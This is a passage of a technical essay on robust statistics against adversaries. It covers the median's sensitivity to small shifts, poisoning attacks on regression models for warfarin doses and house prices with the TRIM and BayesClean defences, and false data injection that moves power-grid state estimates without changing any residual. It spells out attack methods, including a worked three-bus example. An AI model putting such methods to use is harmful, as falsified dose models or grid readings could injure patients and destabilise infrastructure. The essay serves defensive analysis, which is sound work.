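The median of a sample with an odd number of values depends on a single data point. Its AIF is √N, which is about 100 for a sample of 10,001 and grows without limit as N increases. A rate defined for vanishingly small budgets is of little use here, so it is better to fix the budget and calculate the damage directly.

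Take a large sample from the standard normal distribution, with a median of 0, and suppose the attacker wants to raise the median to m. They have to lift enough values from below m to above it, and the cheapest ones are those between 0 and m. The density of the distribution near its centre is 0.399, so these make up a share of 0.399m of the data. They have to move by m/2 on average. Spread over the whole sample, the average change is

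η = 0.399m × m/2, which gives m = √(2η/0.399)

If η is 0.0001, the median moves by 0.022 and the mean by 0.0001. The attacker has altered fewer than 1 per cent of the values, none by more than 0.023, and all the altered values end up near the middle of the data, where no outlier test would flag them. A squared budget of the same size penalizes larger moves more heavily, but the median still moves by 0.0042, 42 times as far as the mean.

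One wild value reverses the order. The table compares the two kinds of damage for a sample of 10,000 from the standard normal distribution.

| Estimate | Attacker shifts values by 0.0001 on average | One value becomes a million |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.0001 | 100 |
| Huber (b = 1.345) | 0.00012 | at most 0.00033 |
| Median | 0.022 | at most about 0.00025 |

The mean responds only to the total distance that the values move, which is 1 in the first column and a million in the second. The median responds to how many values cross it, however far they move, and a great many values near the centre can cross it by moving very little.

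Whether a shift of 0.022 matters depends on the sample size. With 10,000 values, the median's standard error is 0.0125, so the attack moves the median by nearly two standard errors, enough to affect a significance test. The mean's standard error is 0.01, and the attacker can shift the mean by only a hundredth of that. With 100 values, the median's standard error would be 0.125, and random variation would obscure a shift of 0.022.

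### What Hampel had already measured

Statisticians who hold that robust statistics already covers attackers have a good case here, because Hampel had proposed a measure for small shifts long before. The local-shift sensitivity is the steepest slope of the influence function:

largest value, over all x ≠ y, of |IF(x) − IF(y)| / |x − y|

Local-shift sensitivity measures the effect of moving a little data from x to a nearby point y, as rounding and grouping do. It is 1 for the mean and 1/β for Huber's estimator, or 1.22 at the usual threshold. For the median it is infinite, because the median's influence function jumps from one constant to another at the centre.

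These values agree with the AIF under an absolute budget. Lai and Bayraktar show that with p = 1 the attacker uses the whole budget where the estimate is most sensitive. For an M-estimator of a central value, the AIF is then the steepest slope of ψ divided by its average slope, which equals Hampel's local-shift sensitivity. The newer theory adds other budgets, the attacker's best strategy for each, and a method of designing estimators to withstand those strategies.

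Local-shift sensitivity seemed less important when people had rounding in mind. Honest rounding raises some values and lowers others, so most of its effect cancels out, and an infinite sensitivity at one point in the middle of the data is not a serious concern. An attacker pushes every value in the same direction, starting with the ones in the middle. The median does best on the breakdown point and the largest value of the influence function, but neither measures this vulnerability.

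### How much one protection costs the other

The threshold in Huber's estimator determines how much protection against small shifts an analyst gives up for protection against outliers. The next table shows this tradeoff for normal data. The middle column gives the largest absolute value of the influence function, and the last gives the AIF under a squared budget.

| Estimate | Largest influence of an outlier | AIF |
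|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.25 | grows with √N |
| Huber, b = 0.5 | 1.31 | 1.62 |
| Huber, b = 1 | 1.46 | 1.21 |
| Huber, b = 1.345 | 1.64 | 1.10 |
| Huber, b = 2 | 2.10 | 1.02 |
| Mean | unlimited | 1 |

Most of the protection against outliers comes with little increase in the AIF. Moving from the mean to Huber's estimator with b = 2 caps the influence of an outlier and raises the AIF by only 2 per cent. Going from b = 0.5 to the median, however, reduces an outlier's influence by only 4 per cent and removes the limit on the AIF. An analyst who is unsure which attacker to expect has little reason to choose the median over a Huber estimator with an ordinary threshold.

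Lai and Bayraktar also looked for the best possible compromise, the M-estimator with the smallest AIF among those that keep an outlier's influence below a chosen cap. If f₀ is the density of the data and F₀(x) is the share of the data below x, the slope of the best ψ has the form

ψ′(x) = ν − [λ₂ + (λ₁ − λ₂)F₀(x)] / f₀(x)

wherever this is positive, and is zero elsewhere. The constants ν, λ₁ and λ₂ depend on the cap. Dividing by f₀ makes ψ rise more and more slowly where data are sparse, until it levels off in the tails. Huber's ψ also levels off, but it rises at a constant rate and then stops abruptly.

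Lai and Bayraktar's worked example uses exponential data, which have a long tail on one side. With the cap set at 3, the best ψ levels off 4.8 units above the lower end of the distribution, and the AIF is about 1.008. The mean has an AIF of 1 but no cap. These figures all describe the limit of vanishingly small changes. Lai and Bayraktar leave larger budgets, with which the attacker can start pushing values across the point where ψ levels off, for future work.

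### From a central value to a line

Lai and Bayraktar treat regression in a separate paper, but for shifts in the responses the formula √(N × Σcₙ²) carries over directly, with cₙ now the rate at which the slope moves when response n moves. Adding x to every response must raise the slope by 1, and adding a constant must leave it unchanged. These two conditions imply that

AIF ≥ √N / √Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

and least squares attains this minimum, as the mean does for a central value. In the six-point example from the beginning, the minimum is 0.59. Huber's fit with k = 1 has the same value there, because all six residuals are in the quadratic zone.

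In the six-point example, an attacker who makes small shifts to the predictors alone can move the least-squares slope at a rate of 1.16, about twice the rate for responses. Because the line is steep, moving a point slightly sideways has about the same effect as moving it twice as far up or down.

Like the median, LMS depends on very few data points. Stromberg shows that the LMS fit is always determined by p + 1 data points, where p is the number of coefficients, so a straight line depends on three. An attacker can use the whole budget on those three, and the AIF grows roughly with √N.

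The first stage of an MM-estimator is an S-estimator. Davies, in *Aspects of robust linear regression*, proved that when the errors are normal, an S-estimator moves by at most a constant times the square root of the distance between the original and altered data distributions. Davies measures that distance differently from Lai and Bayraktar, so the constants are not comparable, but the result for the median also involved a square root. With a square root, making a disturbance a hundred times smaller may reduce the damage only tenfold.

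The star data show the tradeoff between the two kinds of protection in a real regression. The table gives the rate at which an attacker with a squared budget can raise the slope by making very small shifts in the log intensities.

| Fit to the 47 stars | Slope | AIF for the slope |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | −0.41 | 3.5 |
| Least squares after removing six outliers | 3.05 | 8.8 |
| LMS | 3.97 | 28.5 |

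The LMS slope depends only on stars 2 and 29, which are just 0.34 apart in log temperature, so small changes to either star tilt the line considerably. Fitting least squares to the 41 remaining stars makes the slope depend on all of them and reduces the AIF by more than two thirds. Using all 47 stars lowers the AIF further, but only because the four giants that spoil the fit also widen the range of temperatures.

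## Poisoned data for drug doses: robust regression against a chosen attack

The attackers so far have been hypothetical, but Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues wrote programs that search for the most damaging data points an attacker could add, and ran them against ordinary and robust regression in *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018). They describe their work as the first systematic study of poisoning attacks on linear regression, although Liu, Li and colleagues had already proposed a defence in *Robust Linear Regression Against Training Data Poisoning*.

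One of the regressions predicts how much warfarin, a blood thinner, a patient needs each week. Too high a dose causes bleeding and too low a dose causes clots. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020) explains how someone could poison such data. The international data set behind these models came from 59 contributors, who supplied an average of 1.7 per cent each, so one dishonest contributor could control about 2 per cent of it.

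### The attacker's problem

Every poisoned point changes the fitted model, so the attacker has to anticipate the fit. Jagielski and colleagues write this as one optimisation problem inside another:

choose P to maximise E(θ_P), where θ_P minimises L(D ∪ P, θ)

D is the clean training data, P the set of poisoned points, θ the model's coefficients, L the loss the analyst minimises, and E the resulting model's error on clean data. The analyst solves the inner problem, and the attacker solves the outer one.

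Here L is the mean squared residual plus λ times a penalty on large coefficients. This penalty, called regularisation, is used to stabilise a fit with many predictors. LASSO penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients, and ridge regression penalises the sum of their squares.

The attacker in this study wants to cause large prediction errors in general, and knows the clean data, the fitting method and the fitted coefficients. They may add points before the fit, up to 20 per cent of the resulting training set. These points may take any values within the range of the clean data, which the researchers rescaled to between 0 and 1.

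Jagielski and colleagues took 1,400 records from each of three data sets: warfarin patients, loans (where the response is the interest rate) and house sales. They used a third of the records for training, or about 467, so the largest attacks added about 117 points. After they converted categories into numbers, the warfarin data had 167 predictors, the loan data 89 and the house data 275.

In earlier attacks of this kind, which targeted classifiers, the attacker chose only the predictor values. In regression the attacker can also adjust the response, and the best of the new attacks produced 6.83 times the error of an adapted older attack. Keeping the training data secret gave little protection, because attacks built on a substitute sample usually did about as much damage as those built on the real one, although on house prices the ratio ranged from 0.48 to 1.78.

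### What happened to the doses

The next table shows how far the predicted warfarin doses moved when 20 per cent of the training data were poisoned.

| Share of patients | Change under LASSO | Change under ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | at least 37% | at least 32% |
| 75% | at least 93% | at least 88% |
| 50% | at least 139% | at least 151% |
| 25% | at least 224% | at least 274% |
| 10% | at least 359% | at least 460% |

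Jagielski and colleagues describe some of these figures as averages, but they are quantiles. The median dose before the attack was 30 mg a week, and an increase of 139 per cent would raise it to about 72 mg. With 8 per cent poisoned data, half of the doses still changed by 75 per cent or more. A model predicted all of these doses, and no patient received them.

No one could have predicted this damage from the breakdown point. All responses lie between 0 and 1, so a LASSO model with every coefficient at zero has a loss of at most 1. The fitted model has the smallest possible loss, so its penalty is also at most 1, and its absolute coefficients add up to at most 1/λ. This would hold even if the attacker had written every row of the data. LASSO therefore could not break down in this experiment, meaning that its error could not grow without bound, yet the doses of half the patients more than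 doubled.

### One classical method failed and another held

Jagielski and colleagues then tested defences. The most striking results were on house prices, where the attack multiplied ridge regression's error by 60. Replacing ridge regression with Huber's fit as a defence made the error another 3.28 times larger. RANSAC, which fits models to random subsets of the data and looks for one with few outliers, reduced the damage, but its error was still 4.66 times the clean model's.

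RANSAC probably struggles largely because, like the random searches for LTS, it needs a clean subset large enough to determine the model. A house-price model has 276 coefficients, counting the intercept. If a fifth of the data are bad, the chance that 276 random rows are all clean is about 10⁻²⁷.

The researchers' own defence, TRIM, did far better. On all three data sets, with both LASSO and ridge regression, its error was within 1 per cent of the clean model's or lower. If n is the number of clean points, TRIM solves

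minimise L(I, θ) over the coefficients θ and over all sets I of n data points

It starts with a random set of n points and then repeats the concentration step from the star data, using a penalised fit instead of least squares.

Robust statisticians had published almost the same method five years earlier. Alfons, Croux and Gelper (2013), in *Sparse least trimmed squares regression for analyzing high-dimensional large data sets*, add the LASSO penalty to LTS and minimise

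r²₍₁₎ + … + r²₍ₕ₎ + hλ × (sum of absolute coefficients)

Dividing this by h gives TRIM's objective for LASSO, with h equal to the number of clean points. The two methods differ mainly in how they search and how many points they keep. Alfons and colleagues start from 500 subsets of three points each and suggest keeping three quarters of the data. TRIM starts from one large random subset and requires the number of points to keep as an input. Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that trimmed losses from robust statistics inspired TRIM, and present its use against attackers as their contribution.

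The older theory also ranks the methods correctly. Alfons and colleagues proved that sparse LTS has a breakdown point of (N − h + 1)/N for a sample of N points. If p points are poisoned and h is N − p, this equals (p + 1)/N, just enough to withstand all p. Penalised fits that use every point with a convex loss, such as Huber's, have a breakdown point of 1/N. *Sparse Regression Distilled from a Single Robust Fit* (2026) notes that a single bad leverage point can also break LASSO with absolute residuals.

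Jagielski and colleagues concluded that methods from robust statistics cope with noise but perform poorly on poisoned data. Their results justify a narrower conclusion, because Huber's fit failed but statisticians already knew it was vulnerable to bad predictors, and a regularised form of LTS, which they had given a new name, succeeded. This supports the view that robust statistics already covers attackers, at least for this attack.

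### Were the attack points inliers?

Jagielski and colleagues explain Huber's failure differently. They say their attacks produce inlier attack points, meaning poisoned points close enough to the clean data to escape rejection. If so, a method that looks for outliers would miss them.

Their faster attack shows why this is doubtful. It draws points from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the clean data, which sounds like an inlier attack, but then moves each predictor and the response to one end of its allowed range. If a predictor has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.15, moving every value to 0 or 1 raises the standard deviation to 0.5. Müller and colleagues describe the result as a few isolated clusters in corners where real data rarely occur. When such points made up a tenth of the data, a neural network's error rose only from 0.051 to 0.055, because a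 flexible model can fit the corners and the real data separately.

The defence tests used the slower, optimised attack, but its points do not look like inliers either. In five of the six best versions, the search began with responses at 0 or 1, on the opposite side from the real value. Jagielski and colleagues show that each step of the search moves the response further from the original line. TRIM also succeeded against this attack, and it rejects points only for their large residuals, so the points that did the damage must have had large residuals.

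Leverage explains more, because Huber's loss limits the effect of a large residual but not of an extreme predictor, and a point in a corner has both. Müller and colleagues helped to separate the two with an attack that kept real patients' predictor values and moved only the doses, to the far end of the allowed range. When 2 per cent of the warfarin data were poisoned in this way, LASSO's average error rose from 8.49 to 11.20, and the number of patients with an acceptable predicted dose (within 20 per cent of the right one) fell by 22 per cent. The error of Huber's fit rose from 8.40 to 8.46. On 26 data sets with up to 10 per cent poisoned data, only two of the seven methods did not steadily get worse: Huber's fit and one other outlier-resistant method.

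So Huber's fit withstood grossly wrong responses paired with ordinary predictor values, as expected from the theory. The comparison with the 2018 study is imperfect because the attacks in that study were larger and their designers knew more about the data.

The penalty may explain why Huber's fit did worse than ridge regression. Leverage does not explain it, because ridge regression limits neither factor. Jagielski and colleagues chose the ridge penalty by cross-validation but do not report what penalty, if any, they used with Huber's loss. With 275 predictors and fewer than 600 training rows, a weakly penalised model would be unstable whatever its loss. The factor of 3.28 may therefore reflect a difference in penalties as well as in losses.

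Inlier attacks do exist in other settings. Some databases use a regression line to predict where a key, such as a customer number, will be in a sorted list. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (Sato, Aumüller and Matsui, 2026) studies an attacker who can add keys only between the smallest and largest real keys. It proves that the most damaging single key is always right next to a real one. For the keys 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39, the worst addition is 12, which raises the mean squared error from 0.13 to 0.30. No outlier test would reject a 12 between an 11 and a 13, but the added key does harm because it pushes every later key one place down the list.

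### What TRIM's bound guarantees

Jagielski and colleagues also proved a guarantee for TRIM that holds for any poisoned points whatever. Let α be the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean ones. Then at least (1 − α)n of the n clean points satisfy

mean squared error of the TRIM model on those points ≤ 1/(1 − α) × the clean model's loss on all the clean data

The proof starts from the fact that TRIM could choose the n clean points. The loss on the set it does choose is therefore no larger than the clean loss. At most αn of the chosen points are poisoned, so at least (1 − α)n are clean. The squared residuals of these clean points sum to no more than the total for all n chosen points. Averaging over (1 − α)n points instead of n multiplies the bound by 1/(1 − α).

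At α = 0.2 the bound is 1.25 times the clean loss. Because α is the ratio of poisoned points to clean ones, a training set that is 20 per cent poisoned has α = 0.25 and a bound of 1.33 times the clean loss. In terms of ε, the poisoned fraction of the whole training set, the factor is (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε). It reaches 3 at ε = 0.4 and grows without limit as ε approaches one half, where there would be as many poisoned points as clean ones.

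The guarantee against every possible attacker has three limits. First, it applies to the set of n points with the smallest possible loss, which TRIM may not find. On the star data, the same loop stopped at a line with the wrong slope. Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that TRIM finds only a local minimum, and they rely on their experiments to show that this is good enough.

The guarantee also doesn't cover all the clean data, and the patients it omits may be the ones who matter. Suppose that 80 of 100 patients need about 35 mg a week, and the other 20, who carry a gene variant, need about 20 mg. Doses within each group have a standard deviation of 5 mg, so the clean model, which includes the variant as a predictor, has a mean squared error of 25. An attacker adds 20 invented carriers who all need exactly 60 mg.

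TRIM has to keep 100 of the 120 points. If it keeps the real patients, the squared residuals add up to 2,500. If it keeps the 80 non-carriers and the 20 invented carriers, they add up to 2,000, because the invented carriers all agree with one another and add nothing to the sum. TRIM's objective therefore favours the invented carriers, and the model recommends 60 mg for every carrier, three times the correct dose. The guarantee still holds, because the mean squared error for the 80 non-carriers is 25, below the limit of 31.25, but the error over all 100 real patients is 345, almost 14 times what it would be without the poisoned data.

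The third limit is that TRIM must be given the number of poisoned points, as it was in Jagielski and colleagues' tests. Müller and colleagues poisoned 4 per cent of three data sets and gave TRIM estimates from 0 to 10 per cent. Low estimates left poisoned points in the data and high ones removed good points, so both raised the error. Their improved version, iTrim, tries several estimates and stops when removing more points no longer reduces the training loss by much. On the warfarin data, this brought the typical model's error back to its level without poisoning. iTrim depends on a sharp drop in the loss once the last poisoned point is gone, which happened here because the false doses were so extreme. Poisoned points that fit the data better would produce a smaller drop, or none.

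Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, suggest assuming 20 per cent when the number is unknown. They also built a stronger attack, which produced up to four times the error of the 2018 attack, and reported that TRIM and their new defence both brought the error below that of the clean data. But they measured this error on the points each defence had kept. The first step of the proof above shows that the smallest possible loss on n points is never more than the clean loss, even if some of them are poisoned. In the example of the invented carriers, the points TRIM keeps have a mean squared error of 20, against 25 for the clean data, yet the recommended dose is still three times too high.

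### Attacks that trade damage for stealth

The attacks that TRIM faced in 2018 had one aim, to do as much damage as possible to an undefended model. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, argue that a real attacker would also want to avoid detection, because an analyst who notices the attack may throw the whole data set away. Their attacker maximises

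w × damage − (1 − w) × risk of detection

after rescaling both terms so that neither dominates. The weight w lies between 0 and 1. At w = 1 the attacker cares only about damage, and at w = 0.1 almost entirely about stealth. (Carnerero-Cano and colleagues call this weight α, but it has nothing to do with the α in TRIM's bound.)

They measure the risk of detection against two lines parallel to the clean regression line, one residual standard deviation σ above it and one below. For a single poisoned point with residual r from the clean line, the risk is proportional to

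(r² − σ²)²

This is zero when r is σ or −σ, so the stealthiest points lie one standard deviation from the line. If the errors are normal, about a third of clean points lie further away. These attack points are much closer to being true inliers than the ones from 2018.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested linear regression on four data sets: loans, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of appliances. They poisoned up to 45 per cent of the training data, repeated each test ten times, and compared TRIM, Huber's fit and SEVER, a filter that looks for points with unusual effects on the fit. The attacker knew the training data and the model but not the defence. For each defence they calculated

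gain = (error without the defence − error with it) / error without the defence

so a negative gain means that the defence did more harm than good.

At w = 0.1, most defences had negative gains. Even at w = 1, some defences helped only when less than about 15 per cent of the data was poisoned, and did harm beyond that. Huber's fit did poorly at every weight on all the data sets except appliances. The results for neural networks were similar, though on the loan data the defences did even worse than with linear regression.

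The settings account for some of this harm. Some defences, such as TRIM, need the share of points to reject set in advance. Because the tests went up to 45 per cent poisoned data, the researchers set this share to 40 per cent. If only 10 per cent of the points are poisoned, TRIM then has to discard at least a third of the clean data. Müller and colleagues had already shown that such overestimates are harmful. A defender with a better idea of the poisoned share would do better than these results suggest.

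But TRIM can fail even with the correct number of poisoned points. In a simulated example with one predictor, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues gave TRIM that number, and it still kept some of the poisoned points when more than about 24 per cent of the data was poisoned. In another example, it rejected several genuine points and none of the poisoned ones, and its line ended up further from the correct one than the line fitted without a defence.

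### Why a defence can do worse than none

A calculation for a central value shows how this happens. Suppose the clean data follow the standard normal distribution, and the attacker supplies 20 per cent of a very large sample, all with the same value. TRIM is given this share, keeps whichever 80 per cent of the data has the smallest sum of squared residuals, and averages it. The table shows how far each estimate moves, in standard deviations of the clean data.

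| Estimate | Poisoned values at 10 | Poisoned values at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (no defence) | 2.00 | 0.20 |
| Huber (threshold 1.345) | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Median | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| TRIM | 0.00 | 0.44 |

TRIM removes all the poisoned values when they are at 10, and the estimate is exactly right, but it keeps them all when they are at 1. It still has to reject a fifth of the sample, so it rejects the lowest 21 per cent of the clean values and the highest 4 per cent. The poisoned values and the loss of so many low clean values both pull the estimate up. All three robust estimates end up further from the truth than the mean.

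Defenders of trimming can reasonably reply that a stealthy attack does much less damage per point. In the table, a poisoned value at 10 moves the mean ten times as far as one at 1. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues likewise found in tests that the undefended model's error fell as the attacker put more weight on stealth. An attacker who has to stay close to the clean data needs many more points to do the same harm.

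How reassuring this is depends on how hard it is for an attacker to add more points. Supplying 20 per cent of the warfarin data would take about 12 dishonest contributors out of 59, if each supplied an average amount. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues consider networks of sensors, where many devices come from the same few suppliers and have the same weakness. Someone who can take over one of these devices can take over hundreds more with little extra effort.

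A negative gain is also a poor reason to remove a defence, because the comparison holds the attack fixed. Without TRIM, an attacker can put the values at 10, or at 1,000 if nobody checks. With TRIM, the same attacker does best with values of about 2, which move the estimate by about 0.8. TRIM more than doubles the damage from one particular attack but limits the damage from the worst one. Huber's fit and the median have lower limits in this example, 0.42 and 0.32, but estimating a central value involves no predictors and so no leverage points. Leverage points are the reason for using LTS or TRIM in a regression.

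### BayesClean

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also propose a defence of their own, BayesClean, which does not need to know the poisoned share. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, a model that gives each prediction a standard deviation as well as a value. For an input x the variance is

σ²(x) = noise variance + xᵀΣx

where Σ describes the remaining uncertainty about the coefficients. If poisoned points disagree with the clean ones, the estimated noise variance rises. The range of responses that BayesClean accepts then widens automatically, whereas TRIM would go on rejecting a fixed share.

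BayesClean accepts points within 0.5 standard deviations of the prediction, rejects those beyond 1.5, and flags the ones in between for inspection. In the experiments, the researchers rejected the flagged points too, so the effective limit was 0.5. If the errors are normal, only 38 per cent of clean points lie that close to the prediction, so even an unpoisoned data set would lose more than half of its points.

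The researchers used the same limits for every data set and every poisoned share. They report that BayesClean was competitive with the other defences when few points were poisoned and the attack was aggressive. It did better than most of them once the poisoned share passed 20 to 30 per cent, including against stealthy attacks. They show the gains only in graphs. They again set the rejection share to 40 per cent for the rival defences that need one, which puts those defences at a disadvantage when fewer points are poisoned. DUTI, a defence that uses a small set of known clean data, also did well, except on Boston house prices.

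In the central-value example, BayesClean's rule works as intended. With the poisoned values at 1, it accepts only values between −0.29 and 0.69, which excludes all the poisoned ones, and the estimate moves by 0.18. That is much less than the 0.44 with TRIM and slightly less than with no defence.

However, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues did not test BayesClean against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about the defense. The attacker in their experiments aimed for points one standard deviation from the line, and BayesClean rejects points more than half a standard deviation away.

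If the poisoned values in the example are at 0.5 instead of 1, BayesClean accepts all of them and rejects most of the clean data. The estimate moves by 0.26, compared with 0.10 for the undefended mean. This is still less than TRIM's worst case, so BayesClean may still be the better choice against an attacker who values stealth. But BayesClean also handles obvious outliers badly. Poisoned values at 10 raise the standard deviation so much that the accepted range runs from −0.05 to 4.05. BayesClean then rejects the poisoned values along with nearly half of the clean ones, all from the low end, and the estimate moves by 0.77.

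A real regression has many predictors and limits on the allowed values, so these figures do not predict how BayesClean would do on the warfarin data. An adaptive test would be needed to find out. TRIM also had excellent results in 2018, when it was tested only against attacks designed for undefended models.

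## Power-grid measurements: errors that leave no large residual

An attacker who falsifies meter readings in a power grid can shift the estimate by any amount without changing any residual. Every attack on the drug-dose data, by contrast, changed the residuals, though the stealthy ones did so only slightly.

### The state of a grid as a regression

Transmission grid operators need to know how much power each line is carrying. Their meters are noisy and sometimes faulty, so a computer combines all the readings into one estimate of the grid's state. In the simplest model, called the DC model, the state is a list of voltage angles, one for each bus. A bus is a junction where lines, generators or customers connect, and its angle measures how far its alternating voltage runs ahead of the voltage at a chosen reference bus. In this model, the power on a line is proportional to the difference between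 the angles at its two ends. The DC model is a linear approximation to the more accurate, nonlinear AC model.

The DC model is a linear regression:

z = Hx + e

Here z holds the n meter readings, x the p unknown angles and e the meter errors. H depends on the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. Each meter is a data point, with its reading as the response and its row of H as the predictor values. The estimate x̂ usually comes from least squares, with more weight on the more accurate meters.

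To check for bad readings, the control centre divides each residual by the standard deviation of that meter's errors and adds up the squares. If the errors are normal and no reading is bad, the total follows a chi-squared distribution with n − p degrees of freedom, so an unusually large total raises an alarm. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) describes this as still the most widely deployed test of its kind. After an alarm, the control centre traditionally deletes the reading with the largest scaled residual and fits again, repeating until the total is acceptable.

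Deleting one reading at a time fails when several bad readings mask one another, as the four giant stars did. Mili, Phaniraj and Rousseeuw (1991) argued that grids are especially prone to masking because their regressions contain many leverage points, typically in clusters. A meter on a very short line is one such point, because a tiny difference in angles drives a lot of power through the line. They proposed using LMS and tried it on simulated grids. A later dissertation, *Real-time implementation of high breakdown point estimators in electric power systems* (1994), aimed to identify even "conforming errors", bad readings that agree with one another.

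### Adding Hc to the readings

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how an attacker can make the agreement perfect. The attacker picks any list of errors c for the angles and adds Hc to the readings. If W is the matrix of weights, the new least-squares estimate is

(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

and the new residuals are

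z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The estimate moves by exactly c, and no residual changes. If the original readings would have passed the test, the false ones pass too, however large c is. Engineers call this a false data injection attack.

Liu and colleagues derived this for least squares, but robust fits have the same weakness. Statisticians call an estimate T regression equivariant if, for every c,

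T(z + Hc) = T(z) + c

Any method that chooses x only by the residuals has this property. The false readings and the state x + c give the same residuals as the original readings and the state x, so if x was the best fit to the original readings, x + c is the best fit to the false ones. Least squares, Huber's fit, LMS, LTS and MM-estimators are all regression equivariant. Resistance to outliers does not help, because the attack creates no outliers.

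Even a better estimator would need to be equivariant. When the angles in a grid really change by c, the readings change by Hc, and the operators want the estimate to change by c too. The false readings are the same ones a real change would have produced, so the operators need information beyond the readings to tell the two apart. After the 2009 paper, Kosut and colleagues proposed using prior knowledge of which states are likely.

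### Three buses and five meters

A grid with three buses shows how the attack works. Each pair of buses has a line between them. One bus is the reference, so there are two unknown angles, x₁ and x₂, in units chosen so that a difference of 1 drives 100 megawatts along a line. Meters 1 and 4 are at the two ends of the line from bus 1 to the reference bus, meters 2 and 5 are at the two ends of the line from bus 2 to the reference bus, and meter 3 is on the line between buses 1 and 2. The rows of H are

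(1, 0), (0, 1), (1, −1), (1, 0), (0, 1)

Suppose the true state is (3, 1), the meters' errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the readings are 2.9, 1.1, 2.1, 3.0 and 1.0. Least squares gives exactly (3, 1). The test total is 3.0, well below 7.8, the limit that gives a 5 per cent false-alarm rate.

The attacker wants the operators to believe that x₁ is 4, so c = (1, 0) and Hc = (1, 0, 1, 1, 0). The table shows what happens if the attacker adds 1 to one, two or all three of the readings where Hc is 1. The LTS fit keeps the four of the five readings that fit best.

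| Readings raised by 1 | Least-squares estimate | Test total (limit 7.8) | LTS estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3.00, 1.00) | 3.0 | (2.95, 1.05) |
| Meter 1 | (3.38, 1.13) | 45.5 | (3.06, 1.02) |
| Meters 1 and 4 | (3.75, 1.25) | 33.0 | (3.95, 1.05) |
| Meters 1, 3 and 4 | (4.00, 1.00) | 3.0 | (3.95, 1.05) |

LTS handles one false reading well. With three false readings, the test total returns to 3.0 and both methods produce the false state. An attacker who used c = (−1, 0) instead could make a line carrying 400 megawatts appear to carry 300.

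In the row with two false readings, the test raises an alarm because meter 3 still correctly reads 2.1, while the false state implies a reading of 3. However, the false state fits four meters (1, 2, 4 and 5), one more than the true state, which fits 2, 3 and 5. LTS therefore fits the larger group and rejects meter 3's correct reading. The traditional remedy also rejects meter 3, because it has the largest least-squares residual. Raising meters 1 and 4 by 1 leaves exactly the same residuals as if meter 3 alone had read 1 too low, so an operator cannot tell from the readings which happened.

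### Why half the meters is the wrong figure

Two of the five meters make up 40 per cent of the data, but the figure near 50 per cent that statisticians associate with LMS and LTS does not apply to this small grid. That figure assumes many more data points than unknowns and, more importantly, predictors in general position, which means that any p data points are enough to determine the fit. Two stars with different temperatures, for example, always determine a line. In the grid, by contrast, meters 1 and 4 both measure x₁ and leave x₂ undetermined.

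When predictors are not in general position, the breakdown point depends on the weakest part of the design. Mili and Coakley (1996), in *Robust estimation in structured linear regression*, worked out the highest value that LMS, LTS and related fits can reach. Let d\* be the smallest number of meters whose loss would leave some part of the state undetermined. In the form that Cho, Chen and Ding give in *Calculating the Breakdown Point of Sparse Linear Models*, rearranged slightly, the limit is

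highest breakdown point = [(d\* + 1)/2] / n

where the square brackets mean rounding down. In the small grid, losing meters 1, 3 and 4 would leave x₁ undetermined, so d\* is 3 and the limit is 2/5.

The limit follows from equivariance. By the definition of d\*, there is some c for which Hc changes only d\* readings. Split Hc into two parts, a and b, so that each changes at most half of those readings, rounding up. Since a = Hc − b,

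T(z + a) = T(z − b) + c

These two estimates differ by c, which can be as large as the attacker likes. At least one of them must therefore be far from the original estimate, even though the attacker changed only about half of the d\* meters to produce it. This means no regression equivariant method can guarantee protection against changes to that many meters.

In a large grid, d\* can be tiny because each meter's reading depends only on the angles at nearby buses, so most entries of H are zero. The standard test grid with 300 buses has 1,122 meters and about 300 unknown angles. Liu and colleagues found a column of its H with just four nonzero entries. Losing those four meters would leave one angle undetermined, so d\* is at most 4, and two bad meters are enough to break down the best estimator, a breakdown point of 0.18 per cent. If the rows of H were in general position, d\* would be n −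 p + 1, or 823, and breakdown would take 412 bad meters, or 37 per cent.

The number of readings that LTS should keep also depends on d\*. By Mili and Coakley's result, LTS must keep 1,120 or 1,121 of the 1,122 readings when d\* = 4. Following the usual advice to keep three quarters would make the fit more fragile, because LTS could then discard every reading that depends on a particular angle.

This problem also occurs outside power grids. Cho and colleagues describe a factory assembly line with 26 sensors and 12 unknowns. If the measurements were in general position, it would take 8 bad sensors to break down the most robust fit, but with the actual layout it takes 3.

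The choice of loss still matters within these limits. *Breakdown points and variation exponents of robust M-estimators in linear models* (Mizera and Müller, 1999) shows that if an attacker can alter responses but not predictors, some M-estimators, such as one based on the Cauchy distribution, also reach the highest possible breakdown point. Huber's fit and least absolute deviations do considerably worse.

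Robust statisticians had worked out how fragile these regressions are more than a decade before the 2009 attack. Mili, Cheniae and Rousseeuw (1994), in *Robust state estimation of electric power systems*, called d\* − 1 the surplus of a grid and showed that it limits what LMS and LTS can do. This is good evidence that robust statistics covers attackers, in the sense that its worst-case theory is correct. But under that theory the estimator can withstand only one bad meter out of 1,122, and a better estimator would not raise this limit.

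### How many meters an attacker needs

In a longer article with the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) used the DC model to simulate the attack on five standard test grids. Each grid has one meter at every bus, which measures the net power entering there, and two meters for every line. The table gives their results for the 300-bus grid.

| Attacker's goal | Meters needed, out of 1,122 |
|---|---|
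| Change any part of the state | 4 |
| Change one chosen angle and no other | about 10 in most cases, always fewer than 40 |
| Change one chosen angle, whatever happens to the rest | at most 27 |
| Change ten chosen angles and no others | 55 to 140 |

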